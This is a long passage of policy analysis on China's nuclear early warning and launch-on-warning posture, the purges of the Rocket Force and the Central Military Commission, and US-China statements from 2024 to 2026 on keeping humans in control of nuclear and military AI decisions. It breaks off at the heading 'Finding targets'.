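Early warning systems sometimes raise false alarms. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack and partly because the ground radars had found nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

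The American and Russian systems guard against such errors by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree, an approach called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of an engine, and radars detect an object in flight. Reflected sunlight can cause a false alarm in a satellite but doesn't affect radar, so a single fault is unlikely to produce both signals. Korda thinks China appears to be developing a similar arrangement with its satellites and radars.

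The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an American analysis of Chinese expert writings, concludes that China probably prefers technical solutions to false alarms over political or regulatory safeguards, which might slow the response. Chinese specialists are interested in fusing data from different sensors into one assessment and hope that artificial intelligence will tell real alarms from false ones. Fusion can improve accuracy, but it weakens the protection of two independent checks. If one program combines the satellite and radar data before an officer sees either, a mistake in that program can corrupt both.

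Korda infers what China is building from its hardware, while the Jamestown study draws on Chinese experts' recommendations, so both could be correct. China may have the sensors to check a warning twice but not require both checks to agree before its leaders act. No public document describes China's rule on this.

The chance that an alarm is genuine also depends on how likely an attack is at the time. Suppose that a system gives one false alarm every ten years and that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. An alarm would then be false more than 99 times in 100, and any sensible leader would wait. Now suppose that a war over Taiwan has raised the daily chance of a nuclear attack to one in a thousand. An alarm from the same system would now be genuine nearly 80 percent of the time. Leaders would have good reason to believe it, but they would be wrong about one time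 in five. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect, which is strongest in the kind of crisis for which China would arm its silos.

War could also make errors more common, because more missiles would be flying, many with conventional warheads, and an enemy might jam radars for reasons unrelated to a nuclear attack. The Jamestown analysts think China's interest in detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft probably serves air and missile defence, not launching before an explosion. If so, fewer events could set off a false nuclear alarm, but ballistic missiles with conventional warheads still could.

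China and other states could help reduce the danger by notifying each other of launches. Before its test into the Pacific in September 2024, China notified the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but not Japan or the Philippines. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of some launches. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that China has shown no interest in a regular notification arrangement with the United States and suspended the two countries' arms control consultations in April 2024.

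*USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the written US procedures that tell officers how to avoid and manage warning errors. It suggests that nuclear states should share such procedures with each other as a minimum first step. The secrecy around China's system makes this difficult, and a state that describes how it checks an alarm also gives an enemy some idea of how to deceive it.

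### Holding the decision and judging the warning

The Jamestown analysts think China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system as part of an early warning counterstrike. If they are right, its leaders would still have to order any launch.

Judging the warning is harder. The leaders would need time to find out whether both kinds of sensor had detected the attack, how many missiles were coming, and whether a fault or a conventional strike could explain the warning. They could do some of this in 18 minutes, but in three a leader can do little except accept or reject what the warning officers tell him. If he accepts it, the officers who declared the alarm genuine and the engineers who designed their warning system have already made much of the decision.

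Central custody used to create a delay between an alarm and a launch as a side effect, because the warheads first had to be moved to the missiles. Keeping warheads in the silos removes that delay, leaving only the leaders' own restraint and whatever locks the warheads have to prevent a launch.

A launch-on-warning system gives China's leaders the option of firing early without forcing them to, and China's traditional strategy is to absorb an attack and retaliate later. How easily they could choose to wait would depend on what they expected to survive. Kristensen and colleagues, who expect some launchers in mountain tunnels to survive any attack, suggest that a larger arsenal might make the leaders less anxious about losing it. If the CSIS model is closer to the truth, the leaders would have to weigh a possible false alarm against the loss of nearly all their intercontinental missiles. More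 mobile launchers and quieter submarines would thus give them more time to think, though both are part of the buildup that worries Washington.

Training may push the other way. Kristensen and colleagues describe an exercise in November 2021 in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues do not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional. A nuclear battalion would have needed an order from Beijing, and by the estimates above, an order sent at that moment would have arrived too late for the crew to fire.

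## The purges of the Rocket Force and the military leadership

To keep armed missiles in silos, Xi Jinping would have to trust Rocket Force officers with them. Since 2023 he has purged all four men who had commanded the force under its present name and five of the seven members of the 2022 Central Military Commission (CMC).

### The Rocket Force, 2023 to 2025

On 31 July 2023 Xi promoted two outsiders to general and gave them the top two posts in the Rocket Force. Wang Houbin, previously a deputy commander of the navy, became commander (Caixin, *China Appoints New Leadership for Missile Force*, 2023). Xu Xisheng, a career air force officer, became political commissar. They replaced Li Yuchao and Xu Zhongbo. According to *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (2025) by Erickson, a specialist on the Chinese military at the US Naval War College, China had never before replaced both leaders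 of a service on the same day.

AFP's *China replaces nuclear arsenal Rocket Force leadership* (2023) reported that Xinhua, the state news agency, gave no reason for Li's removal. The South China Morning Post's *China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief* cited unnamed military sources who said he and other senior commanders were under investigation. In Radio Free Asia's *China's Xi replaces commander of the country's nuclear arsenal*, Yao Cheng, a former Chinese navy officer, said the case had little to do with corruption and that Xi wanted the force to fight a war, which its leaders did not want to do. Yao's account is rumour, and later events fit the press reports of corruption better.

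By Erickson's count, at least eight Rocket Force generals were purged between July 2023 and August 2024. They included Li, his predecessors Wei Fenghe and Zhou Yaning, two deputy commanders, a chief of staff and a former head of the equipment department. The military had announced in July 2023 that it was investigating weapons purchases going back to 2017. Party investigators also detained at least five leaders of the defence industry, including the head of China's largest missile manufacturer.

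Wang held the post for a little over two years. On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled him and eight other senior officers, and it accused him of financial crimes involving very large sums. It isn't clear who replaced him. Xi has also removed He Weidong, Li Shangfu and Miao Hua, three CMC members who attended Wang's promotion ceremony in 2023.

### The Central Military Commission

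The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) lists most of the dates for the seven members of the CMC after the 2022 Party congress.

| Member in 2022 | Role | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Investigation announced around 24 January 2026; the Party expelled him on 21 September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | The Party expelled him on 17 October 2025 |
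| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Lost his post in October 2023; the Party expelled him on 27 June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Same dates as Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | The Party expelled him on 17 October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of anti-corruption work | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

On 28 August 2026, China's legislature removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state commission that mirrors the Party's, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

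The official charges against the two men are broad. Xinhua's short English notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline* (2026), mentions only serious violations of discipline and law. Xinhua also quoted longer documents that accused them of forming cliques and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party", according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). They allegedly took huge sums and helped others win promotion, and the Party sent their cases to military prosecutors, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026).

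The allegation most directly related to nuclear weapons is unofficial. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Zhang was accused of leaking nuclear secrets to the United States. The official notice did not mention nuclear secrets, as *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), an article on the American aggregator site Freedom Bunker, acknowledges. Unless better evidence appears, we can infer little from the allegation about why Xi removed him.

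The widely repeated figure of more than 100 purged officers is also uncertain. It comes from *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), a CSIS study that counted 101 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022. Beijing had officially purged only 36 of them by February 2026. The researchers inferred the other 65 mostly from officers' absence from meetings they should have attended. This method is reasonable because absence has often preceded an announcement, but it can wrongly include people who were ill or had changed jobs.

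In late October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, 16 of them from the military by Freedom Bunker's count. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but filled none of the empty seats on the CMC, as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reported. In early November Xi and Zhang were still the CMC's only members. A new commission is due in the autumn of 2027, according to Business Standard's *China appoints two new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026), so the two-member commission could last another year.

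### Two people on a collective authority

On paper, leaders on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must approve the use of nuclear weapons. On the CMC, that now means Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin. Zhang spent most of his career in the Rocket Force and its predecessor, but in political work and discipline, so he knows the missile force's people very well and has less experience commanding operations. Lin and colleagues note that the CMC no longer has any officer from the operational side of the military.

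A committee improves a launch decision only if its members can challenge the chairman's beliefs. Liu Zhenli, whose department planned joint operations, would have been an obvious person to ask whether a warning made sense or a target was worth hitting. Zhang can still speak up, but he has strong reasons not to after watching Xi remove five colleagues. Civilians on the Standing Committee could also object, but they have less military knowledge.

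The accusations of January 2026 also bear on who would decide on a launch. The military's newspaper said that Zhang Youxia and Liu had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as CMC chairman. If the Party treats weakening the chairman as a grave offence, the chairman probably decides in practice, even if the textbooks describe a collective decision. This is an inference, but it has more support than it did before the purges.

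A smaller commission makes launching on warning easier in one way, because there are fewer people to find and brief in the few minutes available. But an attack could also wipe out the commission more easily. If an attack killed Xi, Zhang would be the only CMC member left.

The purges also reached the offices that would transmit an order from Beijing. Lin and colleagues list the chief of the Joint Staff Department and four of his deputies as purged or possibly purged, along with two leaders of the Joint Operations Command Center, which would probably be the first to receive a launch order. They nevertheless conclude that the bureaucracy can still issue orders and pass them down.

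### What happened to readiness

The Pentagon's 2025 report, as Erickson quotes it, says the removals in the Rocket Force "may be raising questions among leadership about force readiness". It adds that the wider campaign could reduce readiness in the short term but leave the military better off in the long term. That judgement would fit almost any outcome, and it predates the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu.

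The 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report on China's military suggested that the dismissal of the Rocket Force's leaders might be connected to fraud in building missile silos. The repairs to silo lids at Yumen that Kristensen and colleagues saw in the same year would fit this, but the evidence is circumstantial. The 2025 edition describes investigations of several former managers at the China National Nuclear Corporation, the state company at the centre of the country's nuclear industry. The company's head, Yu Jianfeng, had missed public events since at least January 2025.

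Fraud of this kind damages positive control, because a silo whose lid does not open prevents authorised launches as well as unauthorised ones. China's leaders might not learn of the fault until they needed the missile, since the officers responsible for reporting it may be the ones who took the money.

The force carried out long-range test launches in September and December 2024, soon after the worst of the purge, which is evidence that it still works. Large operations seem to have suffered more. In 2024 China began each of two big exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the event that provoked it. In April 2025, after the purge of several commanders responsible for the area, it took 19 days to begin one, and Lin and colleagues judge that the exercise was hastily organised. In December 2025 it took 12 days. Other causes could explain some of the delay, and two exercises a year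 are a small sample.

Of 52 key military posts that the CSIS researchers examined in February 2026, 11 had a confirmed holder and 23 an acting one. Many senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed officers in August, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Acting commanders appear able to run daily operations, but Lin and colleagues doubt whether they have the authority or experience to handle an unexpected crisis. A nuclear alert would be such a crisis, and the commanders carrying it out might be new to their jobs.

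### Would Xi hand over the warheads?

Kristensen and colleagues infer from the purges that Xi is unlikely to hand over warheads in normal times, but they give no separate evidence about where the warheads are.

Xi's own appointments are the best argument for their view. By CSIS's count, 32 of the 35 officers he has promoted to the highest rank since 2020 appear to have come under investigation. Wang Houbin, whom he brought in to clean up the Rocket Force, was purged too. Having chosen so badly, Xi has reason to keep relying on separate storage of warheads.

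But the custodians of the warheads belong to the Rocket Force, the service that the purges hit hardest. Kristensen and colleagues still place Base 67 there, although putting it back directly under the CMC would be the obvious remedy if Xi distrusted the whole service. Xi may think that keeping the warheads separate from the launch crews is enough protection, or he may be less worried about unauthorised use than the purges suggest.

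The charges are also mostly about money and loyalty to Xi. An officer who takes a bribe on a silo contract would not necessarily fire a missile without orders. The Party mixes the two kinds of offence, and said of Zhang Youxia and Liu that their "political and economic wrongdoing were intertwined". Xi would have more reason to hold warheads back if he worried mainly about disloyalty than if he worried mainly about bad equipment, which is a reason to inspect the missiles.

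A purge also does not have to mean lasting distrust, since Xi might believe that he has removed the unreliable officers and can now give the rest more responsibility. Wang's fall makes this harder to believe, because he was a replacement, but a new commission in 2027 could change Xi's view.

The loaded silos seem to be evidence of the opposite. Going by the Pentagon's reports, China may have done much of the loading while Xi was purging the people in charge of it. The silos' construction is weaker evidence of his trust, because it began in 2020, three years before the Rocket Force purge.

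Loading missiles without warheads would reconcile the two. Xi could arm the force in a crisis, and until then the crews would have no nuclear weapons to fire. This is consistent with the low FAS estimate of warheads on launchers. Good evidence that many silos held warheads in peacetime would refute the inference from the purges. Even if the inference holds, it applies only in normal times. To launch on warning in a crisis, Xi would have to give warheads to officers he had only recently appointed or had not yet confirmed.

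### Closer control or more obedient machines

Xi could conclude from the purges that he should keep weapons and launch decisions closer to himself or, conversely, replace some of his officers with machines.

Xi's appointments so far fit the first lesson. In July 2026 he promoted only two officers to general, and one of them, Zhang Shuguang, became the military's new head of anti-corruption work, according to Bloomberg's *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026). *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, interprets the promotions as its title suggests. Kristensen and colleagues' argument about warheads also fits the first lesson. The purges raise the second lesson as a possibility, but neither the published charges nor the new appointments show Xi moving towards it.

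He would have some reason to. ABC Color reported that in a speech published in October 2026, he complained that officials ignore some of the leadership's directives or carry them out wrongly. Sensors in a silo could report a missile's condition directly to Beijing, without a brigade commander who wants a good score deciding what to pass on. The same month, the Party's discipline commission promised to "leverage technology" in its campaign, though it was referring to corruption in general, not nuclear forces. Using machines to monitor officers in these ways is very different from letting a machine decide when to launch.

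The corruption cases give Xi a reason to be wary of automating launch. Before he became defence minister, Li Shangfu ran the department that approved the military's weapons purchases. The expulsions confirmed in October 2026 included former heads of the state companies that build China's rockets and missiles, according to a Bloomberg tally cited by Freedom Bunker. An automated launch system would come from the same companies through the same kind of contract. The people who build it can take bribes, and a hidden fault in launch software could be much harder to find than a silo lid that does not open.

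## The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear use

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Public's Radio (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. The statement took up one sentence in a long summary of the meeting, which also covered Taiwan, trade, illegal drugs and the war in Ukraine.

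Unlike the custody system, the statement puts no physical barrier in anyone's way, so its worth depends heavily on its wording.

### What each government published

The two leaders signed no joint document. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and rival governments' readouts often differ. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared them and found that the American readout largely repeated the previous year's, with the notable exception of the nuclear sentence.

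Beijing's readout also contains the sentence. Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, gave the Chinese version as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The natural translation is that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. The grammar also allows a broader reading, that both countries should uphold a decision to have humans control nuclear use, which would cover more than the decision to use the weapons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English text, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), supports the natural translation, because it describes the need the presidents stressed in the same words as the White House.

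The two governments published the same commitment on nuclear use. The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which China left out of its readout in both languages. A ministry spokesperson included it about three and a half hours later in a separate account, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). China therefore accepted both sentences but put only the nuclear one in its main text. That may have been an editor's choice, or Chinese officials may have been more comfortable making promises about nuclear launches than about military AI in general.

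Neither the White House sentence nor its Chinese counterpart mentions AI; the connection comes from the surrounding passages. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit in English, with the phrase "human control, instead of AI". The added words could matter because a device that fired missiles after a fixed period of silence from Beijing would need only a radio receiver and a timer, not AI. The official readouts seem to rule out such a device, but Xinhua's version, read strictly, does not.

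Some news reports made the statement sound firmer than it was. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) presented it as a promise about what the two countries would do. The leaders had affirmed the need for human control over nuclear use, which is close to a promise but commits them to less.

### From the 2022 pledges to Lima

The United States had been making a similar commitment since 2022, when it joined Britain and France in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The three governments pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy that year contained much the same pledge.

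In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of AI, but they issued no statement on nuclear decisions. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western pledge. Later that month American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva, but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology.

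China also suspended its arms control consultations with Washington in 2024. That left the AI talks as one of the few official settings in which the two governments could still discuss nuclear risk, which helps explain why a passage about AI included a sentence about nuclear weapons.

In September 2024 nearly 100 countries, including China, attended a summit in Seoul on military AI. China declined to endorse the summit's non-binding declaration that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear use, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later Xi affirmed the principle in Lima. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes the Lima agreement as following "months of reported resistance".

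Beijing's refusal to endorse the Seoul declaration in September does not establish that it opposed human control then and changed its mind by November. The declaration dealt with military AI as a whole, and a government may refuse a long document because of one paragraph or because it dislikes the forum. Its nuclear passage also used nearly the same broad formula as the 2022 pledge, covering the actions that inform a decision and those that carry it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Beijing may have been willing to reserve the decision for humans without restricting its use of AI in warning and in transmitting orders. Alternatively, the Americans may have offered a shorter sentence because it was easier to agree on.

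When reporters asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, about China's change of position, he said, "You'd have to go to them on it". He added only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

Asked whether the threat was imminent, Sullivan said he did not believe that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". By his account, the statement was valuable largely because the two governments had agreed on it.

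### What the sentence covers

The statement does not specify which human should have control. A decision by Xi alone, a vote of the Politburo Standing Committee, or a submarine captain acting on sealed instructions would all satisfy it. China's custody system exists largely to keep the wrong person from using a nuclear weapon, a problem the Lima statement does not address. China could give every brigade commander the authority to launch and still comply, although its leaders would have abandoned nearly everything they have done to control their arsenal since the 1960s.

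"Control" is just as loose. In the strictest sense, it means that no weapon is launched until a person gives the order. In a looser sense, a machine may launch unless a person stops it, so a launch could go ahead because a leader was slow or confused. People could also set the conditions for a launch in advance and leave a machine to apply them, and its builders could claim that people had controlled the decision by setting those conditions. Most readers would call that an evasion, but the text does not exclude it.

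The statement covers only the "decision" to use nuclear weapons, so it does not rule out automating the other three steps of a launch. The 2022 pledge also covers warning, which informs the decision, and transmission, which helps to execute it.

The narrowness of the Lima sentence matters most when time is short. If a submarine's missile left China's leaders only about three minutes to decide, they would mostly have to trust the warning system, but their decision would still satisfy the sentence.

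The statement also does not cover an order to raise the alert level of China's missile force. Such an order probably releases warheads from storage, but it is not a decision to use a nuclear weapon. A computer program could therefore recommend a higher alert, or in principle even order one, without contradicting what Xi affirmed.

The statement partly covers targeting. A decision to use nuclear weapons normally includes a decision about what to strike, but planners prepare target lists long before any crisis. If software drew up such a list and a leader under pressure approved the whole plan, he would formally have controlled the decision but might not have considered any target individually.

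The dispute over whether "use" begins at launch or at detonation is important to the no-first-use pledge but makes little difference to this statement. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled, so under either definition a human must decide before launch. But "use" excludes many actions that could start a nuclear war, such as moving launchers into the field or threatening to fire.

Finally, the sentence covers only nuclear weapons. It does not limit how much autonomy China gives its conventional weapons, even if it aims them at American radars or nuclear bases, and it does not cover cyber operations. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue have warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, which could leave either government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style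 safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Humans would still make the nuclear decision, as Xi and Biden said they should, but in a crisis caused by an AI system.

### Neither binding nor verifiable

The 2024 declaration "did not amount to a formal agreement", according to Brookings, an American think tank. China and the United States did not sign or ratify anything, and they set up no procedure for handling a suspected breach. Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would describe the declaration as an agreement, but the White House used the word "affirmed".

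Even a signed treaty would be hard to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union built their arms control agreements around things that satellites and inspectors could count, such as silos and bombers. Whether a person or a program decides on a launch depends on software and procedures inside a command post. If China let American inspectors in and they found an officer at a desk with a launch button, they still would not know whether the system could launch without him, or whether he would ever dare to reject its recommendation. Engineers could also change the software the day after the inspectors left. The Pentagon seems unlikely to accept a similar visit.

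A foreign government can learn somewhat more from how China stores its warheads than from the Lima statement. The evidence about storage is poor, but trains and trucks have to move the warheads, so large changes may leave some trace. Storage practice is also much better evidence of the risk of an accidental or unauthorised Chinese launch. Washington would have more reason to worry if it learned that China had fitted warheads to a hundred silo missiles than if Chinese diplomats stopped mentioning Lima.

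Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests judging the later American and Chinese arrangements on AI as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. The Lima sentence is weak by that standard because it gave neither side any new information about how the other would reach a decision. By contrast, when one country warns another of a missile test, the other can observe the launch and confirm that the warning was true.

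### A new commitment or a cheap one

Sullivan defended the statement, telling reporters "You need to start somewhere" and that human control was a straightforward principle to build on. GZERO Media called it "a big victory" for Biden. The statement was also Xi's own, and Beijing published it in Chinese as well as English. After the purges, a Chinese general or weapons engineer who proposed letting a machine launch missiles would have to explain why Xi should go back on his word. This could have some effect inside the military, though outsiders cannot measure it.

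The statement arguably committed China and the United States to little. Xi and Biden affirmed the need to "maintain" human control, which both already claimed to have, so neither had to change anything. China kept nearly all its warheads in storage, and no public evidence suggested that it planned to automate a launch. The United States, which had asked for the statement, had already made a broader commitment. Biden was also about to leave office. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward, he answered, "No, obviously not". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear what would follow.

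The statement adds very little evidence of how China behaves, because people outside China already had better reasons to think that its leaders made launch decisions themselves. Diplomatically, it requires no change from China today but may constrain it later. If China's engineers one day offered Xi a reliable automatic system for retaliating after an attack on Beijing, adopting it would break a public commitment. Other governments could then cite the statement, even if they could not prove what he had done.

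If Beijing gave up nothing by making the promise, it is not obvious why Chinese officials resisted it for months. They may have seen no reason to give Washington a success, or disliked adopting a rule that Western governments had written first. Either motive would explain the delay without any hidden plan to automate nuclear decisions. The military might also have wanted more freedom to use AI in warning systems. That would be much more revealing, but the only public evidence for it is the difference between the wording at Seoul and at Lima.

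*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other areas of either field. The centre's researchers plan to look for measures that Beijing might accept. Traditional arms control offers few alternatives, since New START expired in February 2026 with no successor.

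### Trump, Xi and the AI dialogue

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed there to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The two sides also announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* interprets the phrase as referring to politics and economics as much as to the military balance, although it sounds like nuclear policy to an arms control specialist.

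In June, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and presented China's proposals for governing it, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Five years earlier, China had warned in an official paper, quoted by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Neither position conflicts with the Lima statement, because Beijing can want people to make the decision to use nuclear weapons and still expect AI to spread through the rest of its armed forces.

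The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York days before Xi's September visit to Washington. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

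At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Beijing wrote in its readout of the summit, which Lonergan quotes, that "AI must be kept under human control".

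Lonergan compares this line to the Lima statement, and the wording is similar, but Lima called for human control of a decision, while the September line from Washington called for human control of a technology. China could have complete control over an AI system, with the ability to inspect it, correct it and switch it off, and still instruct it to launch missiles if the leadership died. The September line therefore covers far more subjects than the Lima sentence but does not cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan also notes that Beijing views AI partly as a risk to the Party's security, so "human control" probably has a domestic meaning that it lacks in a conversation about missiles.

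In its account of the summit, the Trump administration announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Lonergan finds no means of enforcement or verification in the new arrangements.

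Still, an incident channel could help human control in a way the Lima sentence cannot. A leader whose command network is failing needs to know whether the other side is attacking it, and a prompt warning that a rogue AI system is responsible might stop him from assuming an attack. The channel's value would depend on someone answering quickly and the other government believing the warning. Aalok Mehta, an AI specialist at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

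Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was describing AI in general, and the subjects Sputnik listed did not include nuclear command.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them. The three leaders reaffirmed in a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions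 should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as adding that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

If Bessent described it accurately, Xi went well beyond Lima, because the new understanding also covers conventional operations. But it is weaker in requiring only that humans be involved in decisions, rather than control them. An officer who watches a screen while software chooses the targets is arguably involved. Nobody has defined a "major" operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what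 machines recommend.

A bigger difficulty is that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the understanding, according to VOA. In Lima, each government published the sentence in its own name. For Shenzhen, the evidence is the US Treasury secretary's account in a television interview.

| Occasion | What humans should control or take part in | Who put it in writing |
|---|---|---|
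| Western pledge, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | The United States, Britain and France |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Nearly the same as the 2022 pledge | The summit's declaration, which China did not endorse |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | China and the United States, in separate readouts |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI itself | China, in its readout |
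| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Major military operations, nuclear or not | Nobody; Bessent described it on television |

China has neither withdrawn nor repeated the Lima commitment in these later statements. It has moved towards a general principle of human control over AI, which is easier to affirm in public and is less specific about nuclear launches. The Shenzhen understanding would be a more demanding commitment than Lima if Beijing published it in its own words, because China is investing heavily in military AI outside its nuclear forces and a promise covering that AI could constrain work already under way.

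## Automation China pursues in warning systems and conventional weapons

Xi was urging the armed forces to speed up "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into warfare, years before he affirmed human control of nuclear launches in Lima. The Lima statement does not prevent China from using AI in the systems that support nuclear decisions. For conventional weapons, Beijing has proposed a ban so narrow that it could allow a drone that chooses its own targets.

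### Early warning

Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, searched Chinese textbooks, official commentaries and technical papers for signs that the military would use AI and other new technology in its nuclear command system (*Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, 2019). She found research on nearly every task surrounding a launch, but no unambiguous evidence that the military had put AI into the nuclear system or would soon do so.

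She thought China might be more open to new technology than other nuclear powers, because it was still building much of its system and wanted to make up for weaknesses, including in early warning.

Kania found that Chinese strategists worried mainly that a warning system would miss a real attack. The Chinese military seemed less concerned about false alarms than the American and Russian militaries, and had less experience of them. One of her sources is a 2015 strategy textbook edited by Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang of the military's National Defence University. Kania notes that Xiao addressed a Politburo study session in 2014, so China's leaders may know his views.

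When a country planned to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion, it made sense to worry mainly about missed attacks. A missed attack could have destroyed most of its missiles, while a false alarm would have caused an unnecessary alert. If the country launches on warning, however, a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

A warning system that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more real launches. Suppose a program scores each flash a satellite detects from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a missile launch. Nearly all real launches score above 60, but sunlight and fires occasionally reach 75. An alarm set to sound at 60 will catch nearly every launch but raise some false alarms, while one set at 80 will stop the false alarms but miss any launch that scores lower. Officers who fear a missed attack will choose the lower setting. AI is attractive here because a better program separates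 launches from sunlight and fires more cleanly, which reduces both errors.

AI programs learn from examples, and nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers can use test launches and simulations, but they cannot be sure a real attack would look the same. Kania warned that this shortage of data could make false alarms more likely, although she thought the overall effect of AI on errors was hard to judge.

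In 2018 the China Electronics Technology Corporation, a large defence company, showed new warning systems at an air show in Zhuhai. It claimed they could combine radar and satellite data in real time, and that one of them would track a ballistic missile throughout its flight to support "strategic counterattacks and anti-missile operations". The company released little technical detail, so its claims are better evidence of what it wanted to sell than of what the Rocket Force had.

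False alarms seem to be a larger concern in the expert writings that the Jamestown Foundation analysed more recently, as one would expect in a country preparing to launch on warning. But the difference may arise only because the two studies drew on different writers. The Pentagon's figures for China's warning satellites measure how quickly they detect a launch, not whether AI interprets the signals.

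### Finding targets

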